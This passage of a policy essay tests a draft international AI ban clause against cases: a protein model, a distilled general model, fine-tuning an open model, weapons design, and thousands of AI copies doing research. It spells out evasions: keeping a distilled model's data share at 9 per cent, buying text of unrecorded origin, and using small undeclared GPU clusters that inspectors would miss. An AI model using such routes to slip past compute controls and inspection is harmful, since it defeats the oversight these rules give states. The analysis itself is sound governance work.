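The compute limit still works poorly here because it burdens this developer but not a competitor whose protein model takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP and is just as useful to a poisoner. The competitor could train its model with no presumption against it, and the clause would apply only if testers found the danger afterwards. A narrow model is not necessarily safe either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts the steps in developing a biological weapon and marks some as tasks for general-purpose AI and some as tasks for specialised biological tools.

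**The general model trained on a stronger model's outputs** used a fifth less compute than the limit in its own training run. If the stronger model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and wrote 60 per cent of this model's training data, the clause counts 5.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 50 times the limit. Because the model is general, its developer can't rebut the presumption of escape, and a peaceful purpose doesn't help.

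The wider count has its own lower limit of 10²² FLOP. Without that limit, it would also ban a shop's customer-service model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP on the same answers. A developer could still avoid the wider count by keeping the stronger model's share of the data at 9 per cent, or by buying text whose origin nobody recorded. Only the tests in Schedule 1 could then bring the model under the ban.

**The older open model.** The clause adds up all further training, so splitting 2 × 10²³ FLOP into twenty runs wouldn't help the developer. But it ignores the purpose of the training, so a health ministry teaching the model a language it handles badly would break the rule, as would a team teaching it to hack. Neither could claim that the model was narrow. The ministry would need an exemption, which the MIRI draft provides but the sample clause doesn't. A hidden team would also have a fair chance of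 success, because at the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s could finish the work in about five months, and a cluster of that size doesn't have to be declared.

**Weapons design.** This case involves no training, so the compute presumption is irrelevant. If the model could substantially help design a weapon, holding it for that purpose is illegal, though a chemist may use the same model to develop a painkiller. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of scientific advisers, warns that tools for planning chemical reactions and predicting toxicity could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. It adds that these tools could help the organisation anticipate threats that are not on its schedules. A malicious user could look for the same unlisted threats, so a Schedule 1 test based on known weapons would miss part of the danger, but the general criterion would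 still apply.

Enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation. A company that hosts a model can look for suspicious requests, but it can't see what people ask an open model running on their own computers. Tests that are too easy, on the other hand, would cover too many models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. If Schedule 1 treated that result as proof of mass-harm capability, every model as good as o3 would need a justification, including copies that people use only for homework.

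**Thousands of copies doing AI research.** The copies are only running, so a limit on training doesn't affect them until they train something large. Schedule 2 forbids the research without approval, and inspectors can measure computing speed against the limit in paragraph 6. *Keep the Future Human* cites about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for an efficient GPT-4-class model to produce text at roughly the speed of human thought. At that rate, 5,000 copies would need 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,500 H100s at full speed, which is over the limit. Aguirre's own cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow more than 300,000 such copies.

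The same limit would apply to 5,000 copies working together on a cancer drug, so they would need approval even though nobody objects to their purpose. It wouldn't apply to 5,000 copies answering unrelated customer questions. Fifty copies doing AI research would break the rule in Schedule 2, but they would need only about 15 H100s, and inspectors would probably never find them on an undeclared cluster.

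### How the aim changes the clause

A drafter who mainly fears misuse could delete the escape test and use the compute count only to choose which models to examine. The ban would then depend mainly on purpose, access and the weapons tests in Schedule 1. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) supports this approach with an argument from the law of war, under which states review weapons by their intended use and foreseeable effects. On that view, a model can become a weapon when people deliberately build, modify or deploy it for military effect, but not because of its design or training compute alone. The protein model would need closer scrutiny under this version, perhaps with a lower threshold for biological data, while the distilled general model would be legal unless it did well on a weapons test. The health ministry could go ahead. The clause would not cover accidents.

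A clause meant to prevent loss of control would rely mainly on the escape test and the compute presumption, and both would have to bind governments' own laboratories as well as companies. The drafter could leave weapons design to the chemical and biological conventions. Schedule 2 and the limit on running speed would matter more as models improved. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on training would no longer be enough if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could automate much of AI development. They wrote their draft to apply before that point because controls on running models would be more invasive. In late 2026, with AI already doing a growing share of AI research, a drafter with this aim should probably include both Schedule 2 and the speed limit.

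A ban meant to protect rights needs a different clause. A face-recognition program that runs on a phone could fall outside every paragraph of the sample, since it can't kill large numbers of people, resist being switched off or come near the compute limit. The drafter would replace the general criterion with acts and effects, such as scoring people in a way that leads to unjustified treatment, and delete the compute presumption. The schedules would list uses, and some permitted purposes would require a court's approval. Scale would mean the number of people scanned or scored, because the same software can be used to search for one missing child or to watch a whole city permanently.

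States that want all three kinds of protection could put them in separate agreements. Scher and colleagues expect different parts of their draft to end up in different treaties, as happened with nuclear weapons. Separate agreements set up the nuclear inspection agency, prevent the spread of weapons and limit arsenals. A government that rejected any limit on AI training could then still sign the agreement on uses.
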